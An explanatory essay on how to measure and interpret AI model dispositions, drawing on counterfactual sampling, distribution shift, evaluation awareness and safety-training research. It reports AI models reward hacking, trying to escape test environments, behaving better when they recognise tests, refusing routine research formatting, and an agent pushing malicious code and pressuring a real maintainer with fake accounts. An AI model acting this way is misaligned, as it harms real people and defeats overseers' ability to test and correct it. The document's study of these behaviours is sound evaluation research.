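The figure of 0.67 depends on assuming that the sampler would have used the same number in the same way under both wordings. If it would have drawn a fresh number for B, the result is 0.6, which is what Beckers's view of truly random tokens implies. If high numbers rather than low ones led to refusal under B, the assistant would refuse B when u is above 0.4, and the result is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Every possible noise model gives a value between 0.56 and 0.67. They all predict 90% refusals for A and 60% for B, so no number of further tests could show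 which is right.

With more than two replies, the noise model can matter much more. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be four replies from the assistant:

| Reply | Probability before the change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an emergency number | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sends the customer to a pharmacist | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refuses without comment | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| States the dose | 0.20 | 0.50 |

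Suppose the sampler lays the replies end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where u falls. Before the change, u picked the reply that sent the customer to a pharmacist. After the change, the same u picks the refusal without comment if the replies are in the table's order, but picks the reply that gives the dose if the last two are swapped. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so whether the customer gets a safe reply or a dangerous one depends only on an arbitrary ordering.

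The first result is also odd in itself, because the refusal without comment became less likely while the referral stayed as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Roughly, the outcome may switch to another one only if the change made that other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each option t its own random number Uₜ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and picks the option with the highest total:

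choice = the t with the largest value of log P(t) + Uₜ

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly, and with two options it gives the same 0.67 as the simple threshold. In the table's example, it would never switch from the referral to the refusal without comment.

### From one draw to a whole reply

Two groups applied the model to language models in 2024. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the Gumbel-max sampler into the software and stored the random number generator's state at every token so they could reuse the actual noise. Restarting with the same seed partway through a reply doesn't do this, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. In one test, they changed the heroine of a generated story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few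 tokens. With the old noise, it kept the original wording for longer, but Maeve found her lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. They also replaced single tokens in replies to 2,000 questions, and reusing the noise kept the continuations closer to the originals.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, worked from finished text instead and inferred which noise could have produced it. They could then ask how an existing sentence would have read if the model had been different. In one test, they edited a model's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then used the inferred noise to regenerate 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris. About 55% of the new sentences placed it in Rome, and many also changed in unrelated ways. A company could use the same method to ask how a patched model would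 have handled an old incident.

Whether such a result is true of the incident depends on the sampler. An engineer can read the sampler's code, whereas nobody can look up the noise model of a patient's illness. If the code lays tokens on a line in the order of their numbers, the same random number really would have produced the odd results of that ordering. Gumbel-max would give a more natural result, but it would be false of that system. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel-max partly by precedent, since psychologists have long modelled human choices as scores plus noise. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would give other counterfactuals.

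Reusing noise token by token can also preserve the wording of a choice but not its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, and option 2 had meant facing the lion, the token-level method would make "2" more likely, although hiding from the bear suggests caution. Something similar could happen at the pharmacy, where "I'm sorry" may open a refusal or a sympathetic answer. Pona and colleagues first classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carry over the evidence about that meaning. In their experiments, this kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than the token-level method did. For the pharmacy, "refuses" and "answers" are the obvious categories. But the choice of categories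 is another assumption that the tests can't check, because the method is built to average back to the ordinary probabilities.

### Had it been asked, or had it been worded differently

These methods need an actual reply from which to infer the noise. The man who used wording A was refused, and that raises the chance of a refusal under B from 0.6 to as much as 0.67. The customer who closed the window got no reply. Where a reply gives no evidence about the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw fresh noise, so for her request the Gumbel-max model returns the 0.99 that the pharmacy already had.

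Incident investigators are usually in the man's position. Their replays use fresh draws, so they show how often the model would behave well in situations like the recorded one. Anthropic was right to ask about this frequency for the model that stopped its attack once and continued in most of the replays, because the company wanted to know whether the stop was typical. A court that asks whether one person would have received a different reply on a particular night is asking the retrospective question. To answer it, investigators would also need the reply the person got, the details of the sampler and, ideally, its recorded random state.

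## What happens to a disposition when inputs or the model change

Investigators who replay an incident can often restore the model that was running at the time. Predicting what the pharmacy's assistant will do next month is harder, because by then different customers may be writing to it or the supplier may have replaced the model. Either change can lower the refusal rate, but only replacing the model can change how the assistant responds to a given text. The change in customers is an example of what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it meets in use.

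### When only the customers change

Suppose customers have so far sent the three kinds of request in the same proportions as the testers did, with 10% framed as carers' questions, 20% mentioning a prescription and 70% doing neither. The pharmacy then advertises to people who look after elderly relatives. Carers now send half of all requests, prescriptions stay at 20%, and the rest fall to 30%. Nobody touches the assistant, so it refuses each kind as often as before:

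0.5 × 92% + 0.2 × 99.5% + 0.3 × 99.86% ≈ 95.9%

About 414 of every 10,000 dosing requests now get a dangerous answer, up from 100. The assistant still responds to each text with the same probabilities as before the campaign, but a manager who watched only the overall rate would conclude that it had become less cautious.

The pharmacy could have forecast this from its old tests by reweighting them. Each result gets a weight equal to its group's share of future requests divided by its share of the tests, which is 5 for carers, 1 for prescriptions and 3/7 for the rest:

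(5 × 184 + 1 × 398 + 3/7 × 1,398) / 2,000 ≈ 95.9%

The forecast is less precise than the original figure. The margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points either way on the 99%, and is about 1.9 points on the 95.9%. Nearly all of the larger margin comes from the 200 carers' requests, which now determine half of the total.

Reweighting can't help with requests that nobody tested. The tests included no carers who mentioned a prescription, so calculating a weight for that group would mean dividing by zero. If such requests make up 5% of next month's total and the assistant refuses 95.9% of the others, the overall rate could be between 91.1% and 96.1%, and the 2,000 existing results can't narrow that range. The method also assumes that next month's carers write the same sorts of message as the carers in the tests. If the campaign mostly attracts people who write in Welsh, the 92% may not apply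 to them.

A frequency theorist can easily explain the drop from 99% to 95.9%, since there are two populations and each has its own rate. For Voudouris and colleagues, the response function is the same and only the situations have become more or less common. But an account that counts possible requests and weights them by how likely customers are to send them implies that an advertising campaign made the assistant less disposed to refuse. That is hard to accept, because the disposition is supposed to belong to the assistant. Defenders of this account could fix the weights permanently, but they would need a reason to base them on last month's customers rather than this month's.

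A request also counts as the same only if all the text the model receives is the same. If the assistant keeps notes on earlier chats, or the pharmacy lengthens its standing instructions, that text changes even when the customer types the same words.

### When the supplier replaces the model

After an update, the old results describe a different system. If the pharmacy compares the two models using last month's logs and this month's, it will also be comparing different customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a way to avoid this. The company takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using the recorded ones as a guide. Differences between the models' results then can't be due to a change in users.

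If the pharmacy ran its 2,000 requests through both models, it might get these (invented) results:

| Kind of request | Sent | Old model refused | New model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed as a carer's question | 200 | 184 | 198 |
| Mentions a prescription | 400 | 398 | 382 |
| Neither | 1,400 | 1,398 | 1,400 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The overall rate is still 99%, but the failure rate for people who mention a prescription has risen from 0.5% to 4.5%. So the average can fall when no disposition has changed, and it can stay put when several have. (With the new mix of customers, the new model would refuse 98.6% of requests, so the pharmacy should probably install it anyway.)

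OpenAI cautions that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A fixed set of conversations is also limited because the earlier replies in each one usually came from an older model, and customers talking to the new model might have asked different follow-up questions.

### Lost, masked, or never that broad

In the chat window, the pharmacy's assistant has always refused to recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol. Suppose the pharmacy now gives it a tool that fills in customers' medication calendars. A customer asks it to schedule such a dose for every evening, and it does.

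The assistant may have lost its disposition to refuse, perhaps because the supplier retrained the model to use calendars. Or it may still have the disposition, but the calendar task masks it, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. It may also never have had a disposition to refuse dangerous doses in general, only one to refuse typed questions about them, in which case "refuses dosing requests" was too broad a name.

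People can disagree about whether a disposition was lost or masked in a real case. In the lawsuit over Sam Nelson's death, the family points to the arrival of GPT-4o, which suggests the disposition was lost, while OpenAI points to the additional prompts, which suggest it was masked.

A loss is the easiest of the three to check. The testers send the old requests through the old chat window, and if the assistant now answers those too, the disposition is gone. If the weights are unchanged, Lewis would say the bare model can't have lost any disposition, because exact duplicates have the same dispositions.

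Telling a mask from a narrow disposition is harder, because in both cases the assistant refuses in the chat window and complies in the calendar. More tests can help. If the calendar is a mask, removing it should restore refusals, even for wordings nobody has tried. The calendar would probably also weaken other refusals, such as refusals to schedule a dangerous fast. If the disposition was narrow, the assistant should also fail to refuse in some cases unrelated to calendars, such as when the request arrives as a table or a poem.

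But suppose the testers find that the calendar is the only gap. "Disposed to refuse, but masked by the calendar" and "disposed to refuse outside the calendar" then predict the same behaviour. Choi would see only a difference in wording here, as with the packed glass. To find a further difference, someone would have to look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says such investigations are part of the reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards present-day safety work. He writes that inquiries into unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which features of the context drove its decision. He adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

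How developers train a model can affect which diagnosis is right. If they penalise every instance of cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model may just learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Its disposition to cheat would then have narrowed, though it would appear to be gone. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to remove the disposition itself. When the monitor detects cheating during training, their method confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, but so far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. In Lewis's terms, they are trying to gather the causal basis of an unwanted disposition in one place and then remove it.

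### Success for the wrong reason

Harding and Sharadin offer a test for dispositions that are narrower than their names. They designed it for abilities, as part of what they call the conditional analysis of model abilities. Put formally, a model M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across many tasks:

if M's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then M succeeds at X

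In this account, the "directed at" clause replaces trying, and it doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions. Testers may choose any prompting style or sampling settings as the background conditions, since a model can have an ability that shows only with the right prompt.

Harding and Sharadin propose testing what an output is directed at by changing the input. An output counts as directed at X if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to X and stays the same when she changes something irrelevant. If a model is adding when it answers "57" to 23 + 34, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to reply "57" to every question will also get 23 + 34 right, but changing 23 to 24 won't change its answer, so it isn't adding. A model told to pick a random number between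 50 and 60 may answer 57 by luck, but rewording the question can then change its answer even though the sum is the same.

In a full evaluation, the tester discards every output that fails this test and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest. If very few outputs remain, Harding and Sharadin advise against drawing conclusions.

Their historical example is a 2019 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was relying on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion whose words nearly all appeared in the premise. This shortcut often works, but it fails for a pair like "The nurse was paid by the pharmacist" and "The nurse paid the pharmacist", where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. When the researchers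 wrote sentences for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did much worse. It had a narrow ability that happened to produce the right answers on the standard tests. Nothing had masked a broader ability to reason from one sentence to another, and no retraining had removed one.

The test needs some changes before it can apply to refusals. The pharmacy wants to know whether its assistant's refusals are directed at keeping dangerous doses from customers, not whether the assistant would succeed if it tried to refuse, since nearly any model can. If testers change a dangerous dose to the one printed on the packet, which is a relevant change, the assistant should answer instead of refusing. It should still refuse if they only replace the drug's brand name with its generic name, which is an irrelevant change. Because replies are partly random, the testers should compare refusal rates over many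 runs instead of single outputs.

Suppose they write 100 pairs of requests, one dangerous and one harmless, that differ only in the dose. The assistant refuses 97 of the dangerous requests and 90 of the harmless ones. It would score 97% on a safety test made up only of dangerous requests, but the pairs show that it mostly reacts to something both versions share, perhaps any mention of a drug. The second pharmacy's filter has the opposite problem, because it refuses the stored requests but lets one through if a single comma changes.

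Harding and Sharadin would still let the second pharmacy make a more limited claim. They distinguish general abilities from abilities in a particular deployment, for which the tester considers only changes that could occur in use. Some customer-service products let people choose from a fixed menu of questions. If the second pharmacy replaced its text box with a menu of the 1,980 stored requests, its filter would be perfectly reliable in that deployment.

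In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that judge models, which decide whether another model's reply breaks a rule, can change their verdict when apparently irrelevant rules are added. One reply told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown that rule alone, but found no violation when the same rule appeared in OpenAI's much longer list of rules for its models. When a judge's two verdicts conflicted, the one based on the longer list was nearly always more lenient, and every model tested became less consistent as the list grew. The added rules may sometimes be relevant because they create exceptions, but that seems unlikely to explain why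 the inconsistency grows with the length of the list.

This matters to the pharmacy even if its assistant never judges anything, because testers often use judge models to score replies. If the pharmacy adds 50 rules to its scoring guide, the assistant's measured failure rate may drop even though the assistant and the customers haven't changed.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits to their test. It can't distinguish two dispositions that lead to the same behaviour in all circumstances. For some very specific tasks, every change is relevant, so there is nothing to hold constant. Behaviour alone may never be enough to show which explanation is best, so testers may have to look inside the model. For refusals, relevance also depends on policy. Whether "I'm caring for my father" is relevant to a dosing request depends on what the pharmacy thinks carers should be told, and until the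 pharmacy decides, nobody can say whether the gap between 92% and 99.9% is a fault.

### Safety training that stays narrow

Training a model to behave well may change its disposition, or only its behaviour on cases like the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

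| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model acts well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

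In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only a third, which is surprising because every training example showed an AI declining to do almost exactly what the test tempted the model to do. Examples in which the AI also explained what would be wrong with the act reduced misbehaviour much more.

The last row is more important for dispositions. In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so they look nothing like the test. Yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the test score without improving results on the held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this is risky, because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the problem.

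They also tried to explain why the model had misbehaved. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and they think this taught it to behave well in chats but not when acting on its own. If so, its disposition to behave well, like the one in the calendar example, covered fewer situations than its name suggests. One piece of evidence is that adding tool descriptions to the safety training helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

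In one version of the research-sabotage test, the researchers changed only the AI's name in the story. This change should be irrelevant, but the model misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a different name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. The strange name could then be a mask that suppresses Claude's usual conduct. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

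Seven months later, Lindsey still reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some evidence, however, suggests that training can change a disposition broadly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to correct ten known faults, such as deceiving users and flattering them. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and in audits that used long conversations. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out narrow fixes, though this is a guess. Chen and colleagues also report that the methods worked on models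 up to 4.7 times larger, but each larger model needed its own training, so this result doesn't show how broad any one model's new disposition is.

### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found almost the reverse of what happened with the test-like dilemmas. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without warning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the trained model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and about 6% of the time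 on a wider set fixed in advance.

Two variations on the experiment help explain the result. In one, the user in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but didn't become malicious in general, so the code alone can't explain the broader misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like the sort of character who would write such code, which in the class examples was a helpful teacher rather than a saboteur. In the other variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its broader misbehaviour then appeared only with the phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of ordinary questions without finding the misbehaviour.

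Researchers later found the same pattern with more unusual training data. When they trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, it began to express nineteenth-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which researchers at OpenAI published in June 2025, provides some evidence that the original good behaviour had been masked rather than lost. They found that a pattern of internal activity, which they associated with a toxic character, strongly influenced whether a model gave misaligned answers, and that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore the good behaviour. Restoring it would probably have taken much longer if training on insecure code had erased whatever produced it. This suggests something like a mask, although this one is in the model's weights, whereas the packing around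 a glass is outside the glass. The case fits Lewis's definition awkwardly, because the retrained model is no longer an intrinsic duplicate of the original.

A 2026 experiment at Anthropic fell between these extremes. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 80 training environments, all taken from Anthropic's real training. In simulations, Hacker Opus tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. The model had done nothing comparable before this training. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker Opus was still no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot.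 But it would comply with such requests if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

The effects of training on insecure code spread to nearly everything, cheating spread to other graded tasks, and declining to blackmail hardly spread. Nobody has a settled explanation for these differences. Astral Codex Ten discusses one by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who thinks that reflexes, such as a habit of writing in a clickbait style, carry over from training to everyday use, while elaborate plans to reach a goal do not. His explanation fits Hacker Opus fairly well, but it is based on his experience with the models, not on an experiment.

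### Which views have trouble with these results

None of this refutes a strict frequency theorist, because she made no prediction. The training produced a new system with no record, so there was no count of the insecure-code model's answers about historical figures until someone asked it. Her caution looks wise for the test-like dilemmas, where a better score on one set of cases didn't carry over to others. But developers have to decide which updates to release before such counts exist, so they must judge which old results still apply, and her view doesn't help them do that.

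The conditional view also does not predict which true conditionals will become false if the supplier retrains the model. The results instead undermine the habit of naming a disposition after a human category, such as "refuses dangerous requests" or "behaves ethically", and assuming that the model's behaviour divides into the same categories. In these experiments, its behaviour depended on the name of the AI and on whether a grader was present.

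The powers view can explain both emergent misalignment and the narrow results, so it predicted neither. If one thing inside the model is responsible for both honest code and decent advice, changing it through training on code should affect the advice, and the toxic-character pattern is a candidate for such a thing. A powers theorist can explain the narrow results by saying that declining to blackmail in one scenario has a separate basis from behaving well elsewhere. Results would support the view only if someone identified the basis first and then correctly predicted what a round of training would change. So far, researchers have mostly observed the change first and looked for its basis afterward.

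The probabilistic view of Voudouris and colleagues is the easiest to prove wrong, which is partly to its credit, because a response function is a definite claim about which features matter. Someone who had carefully measured Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to sabotage research as a function of incentives and oversight, always under the name Claude, would have underestimated it for an AI with another name. Voudouris and colleagues would reply that the science progresses by finding omitted features. They also hold that systems can be compared even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts, which now looks optimistic, at least for systems whose training differed in ways the tester doesn't know about.

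A sceptic may complain that no possible test result counts against the claim that an assistant has a disposition to refuse. Someone who believes in the disposition can say that a refusal shows it, and if the assistant fills in the calendar instead, they can say the disposition was masked or was narrower than people thought.

The complaint does not fairly describe the second excuse. Suppose the pharmacy told its regulator that the assistant refuses dosing requests, then said after the calendar incident that the assistant was only ever disposed to refuse typed questions. The pharmacy would be admitting that its original claim was false. That admission doesn't refute the general idea that assistants have dispositions, but the regulator had not asked about that idea.

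Calling the disposition "masked" is more dangerous than calling it "narrower", because it keeps the original claim. It is a fair defence if the pharmacy also makes a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that with the calendar switched off, the assistant will refuse at least 490 of 500 new requests written by an outsider. If the assistant refuses only 400, the pharmacy was mistaken. The pharmacy might then name a second mask, and later a third. No rule fixes how many are too many, but once the conditions that supposedly mask the disposition are more common than those in which it shows, it is more honest to call the disposition narrower. If every customer's session includes the calendar, the deployed system will schedule the dangerous dose whether the disposition is masked or narrower.

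The frequency theorist can make the same excuse. After any failure, she can say that calendar requests belong to a different class from the 2,000 tests, so the 99% figure is still correct. That is true, but then the figure never applied to the request that went wrong.

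## What tests show when a model may recognise that it is being tested

The pharmacy can check the calendar's effect by switching it off and seeing whether the refusals come back. If the model replies differently to requests that look like tests, the pharmacy can't check that effect the same way, because without testing it would have no results.

Suppose a third pharmacy's assistant refuses every dosing request that it takes for a test, but only 60% of those it takes for real. ("Takes for" needn't involve any awareness. It means that the probability of a refusal depends on features of the text that are common in tests and rare in customers' messages.) Of the testers' 2,000 requests, 1,950 were neat and impersonal, and the assistant took them for tests and refused them all. It refused 30 of the other 50. Its score is 1,980 out of 2,000, the same as the first pharmacy's. But real customers misspell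 the drug and complain about their doctors, so the assistant takes only 5% of their requests for tests, and its refusal rate in use is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 60% = 62%

Another 20,000 requests of the same kind would only make the 99% estimate more precise. With the Welsh drafts, the testers had missed a group of customers, and they could sample that group once somebody thought to check other languages. The third pharmacy's testers have a harder job, because whatever lets the model recognise their requests as tests will probably be in the next batch too.

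The model receives no information about the sender except the text, so identical texts produce the same response probabilities whether a tester or a customer sends them. Strictly speaking, then, the assistant is disposed to behave well when the text resembles a test, whoever wrote it. A tester who succeeds in writing like a customer will therefore see how the assistant responds to customers.

A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model with evaluation awareness suspects somebody is checking its conduct, and may behave better than usual. A model with simulation awareness believes the people and computers it deals with are simulated, and may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real ones.

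### Finks inside the bearer

Lewis's sorcerer was separate from the glass he protected, whereas the third pharmacy's model has something like a fink inside it. One could say that the model is disposed to give out dangerous doses and that recognising a test suppresses this disposition. One could also say that it is disposed to refuse whatever looks like a test and to answer much of the rest, and that no other disposition is being suppressed.

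Sungho Choi and Toby Handfield deny that dispositions can have intrinsic finks, and they use this to separate dispositions from categorical properties such as shape. Someone who carefully counted the corners of a triangular cushion would normally get three. If the cushion contained a mechanism that turned it square as soon as anyone started counting, she would get four, even though the cushion was triangular until she started. Fragility seems different, because a glass with a built-in mechanism that toughens it at the moment of any blow is just a glass that doesn't break when struck.

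Handfield and Alexander Bird made a related argument in 2008 about people who follow rules. Somebody who understands addition will still get very long sums wrong, because she tires or loses her place. Other philosophers had suggested that she is disposed to answer every sum correctly and that her limitations mask this disposition. Handfield and Bird replied that her tendencies to tire and lose her place are also dispositions of hers, so they don't mask a simple disposition to add correctly, because she has no such disposition.

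Randolph Clarke in 2008 and Lauren Ashwell in 2010 argued that intrinsic finks are possible, and Ashwell argued the same for intrinsic masks. The way people talk about character supports them. A man with a violent temper may have trained himself to leave the room whenever he feels it rising. The training is as much a part of him as the temper, but his family may still say he has a violent temper and worry about what he will do when drunk. It would also be odd if a glass stopped being fragile just because the sorcerer moved a protective device from the shelf beside it into its stem.

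Choi can answer that the bowl of that glass is still fragile, much as the dangerous disposition belonged to Willie's brother and not to Willie. Choi can also say that the man is disposed to violence when provoked and drunk, which is what worries his family.

"Mask" fits the model better than "fink" because its weights don't change while it reads a request. On Clarke and Ashwell's view, one may say the model has a masked disposition to answer dosing requests, while on Choi's view it has only the two narrower dispositions. A regulator should expect a refusal rate of 62% on either view.

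But the masked description works equally well in reverse. The model could have a general disposition to refuse, which the signs of a real customer mask. The refusal rates fit both descriptions. To choose between them, someone would have to find and disable the part of the model that responds to signs of a test. If the refusal rate then fell to 60% for all requests, that would be a reason to treat the disposition to answer as the underlying one. Without such evidence, Choi's description is safer for an auditor, because to use it she has to state the condition under which the model behaves well.

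### Making tests that pass for ordinary use

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their audit, but this result would mean little if the models had recognised the audit as a test. The team built the audit on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the software tools' responses, while a second model does the task. In its basic form, Petri often supplied suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses. The team therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends and made a version of Petri that closely imitates it.

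They checked its realism against AISI's own work. They took records of staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each one as a task, and ran those tasks through the simulation, which gave them real and simulated transcripts of the same kind of work. They showed models one of each and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most models were right less than half the time.

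This figure has a simple connection to the gap in behaviour that worries the pharmacy. Suppose a model's refusal rate is d higher on tests than in use. Somebody sees only how it treated one test request and one real one. If it refused just one of them, she guesses that this was the test, and if it treated both alike she tosses a coin. Her chance of being right is

1/2 + d/2

For the third pharmacy, d is 0.99 − 0.62 = 0.37, so she would be right 68.5% of the time without reading the requests. Conversely, if no method could be right more than 62% of the time, that would give a useful but loose guarantee that no behaviour differs by more than 24 percentage points between the two settings. But the 62% figure doesn't establish this guarantee, because asking the model is only one method and its answer may not draw on everything that affects its behaviour.

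The close match also held only for ordinary coding tasks. When a scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell it from real use, and they often pointed to the high stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, and they call awareness that comes from fake-looking tools or users environment-driven. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven awareness, but task-driven awareness may be unavoidable because models are probably not yet doing the dangerous tasks in real use. Task-driven awareness would be harmless if the same tasks did come up in real use, because they would arouse the same suspicion there. OpenAI's method of continuing real conversations avoids much of the problem for ordinary requests, but it can't cover situations that no user has yet put a model in.

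Models also mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, after which the model often carried on as if the scenario were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this shows very little because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

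In the test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research that they described as concerning. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when a researcher preparing the study asked it to format some text describing the scenarios. It said it didn't want to assist with research involving deception. One case can't establish how often such refusals happen outside tests, but it shows that they weren't confined to simulations.

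Finding no sabotage in a test does not rule out sabotage in deployment. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. A tester can create that confidence only by deceiving the model completely.

### The rates in AISI's July incident

In July 2026 AISI deliberately gave the models it was testing access to the open internet, but it did not expect them to act against real people. It was comparing two simulated computer networks, on which agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

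What is the rate of unsanctioned behaviour? The reference class problem turns up at once:

| Models counted | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The count of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The overall 8.2% is an average across seven models, weighted by how often AISI used each one, so it does not describe any particular model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and their rates had stayed the same, the average would be 3.4%.

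The zero is limited evidence about any single model, because the five models shared 44 runs, or about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could have a true rate as high as 28%, which is above the rate observed for Mythos 5. The interval for Mythos 5 is also wide, from about 11% to 35%.

Even those intervals depend on the runs being independent, but one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Counting actions instead of runs would be worse, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attempt, in a single run, to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Counted by run, Mythos 5's rate is 1 in 43, or 2.3%.

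The instructions also varied. In some runs, a configuration error made the task appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the misbehaviour, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed. A company that plans to give its agents only achievable tasks would want a separate misbehaviour rate for those runs.

None of these figures shows whether the agents believed their targets were real. AISI said in its first report that it couldn't be certain when an agent understood that its actions affected the real world. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it might have left a real person alone.

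### Had it known that the target was real

That defence is a counterfactual claim, and AISI set out to test it. In October, AISI (2026) announced an investigation into whether a failure of alignment, meaning the model's failure to act as intended within its given limits, had contributed to the incident. In the transcript, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which gave the defence some support.

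When the transcript of a task grows too long for a model to read, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 per model.

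Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with the full set of clarifications. "Continued" covers preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still did in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval from about 4% to 30%).

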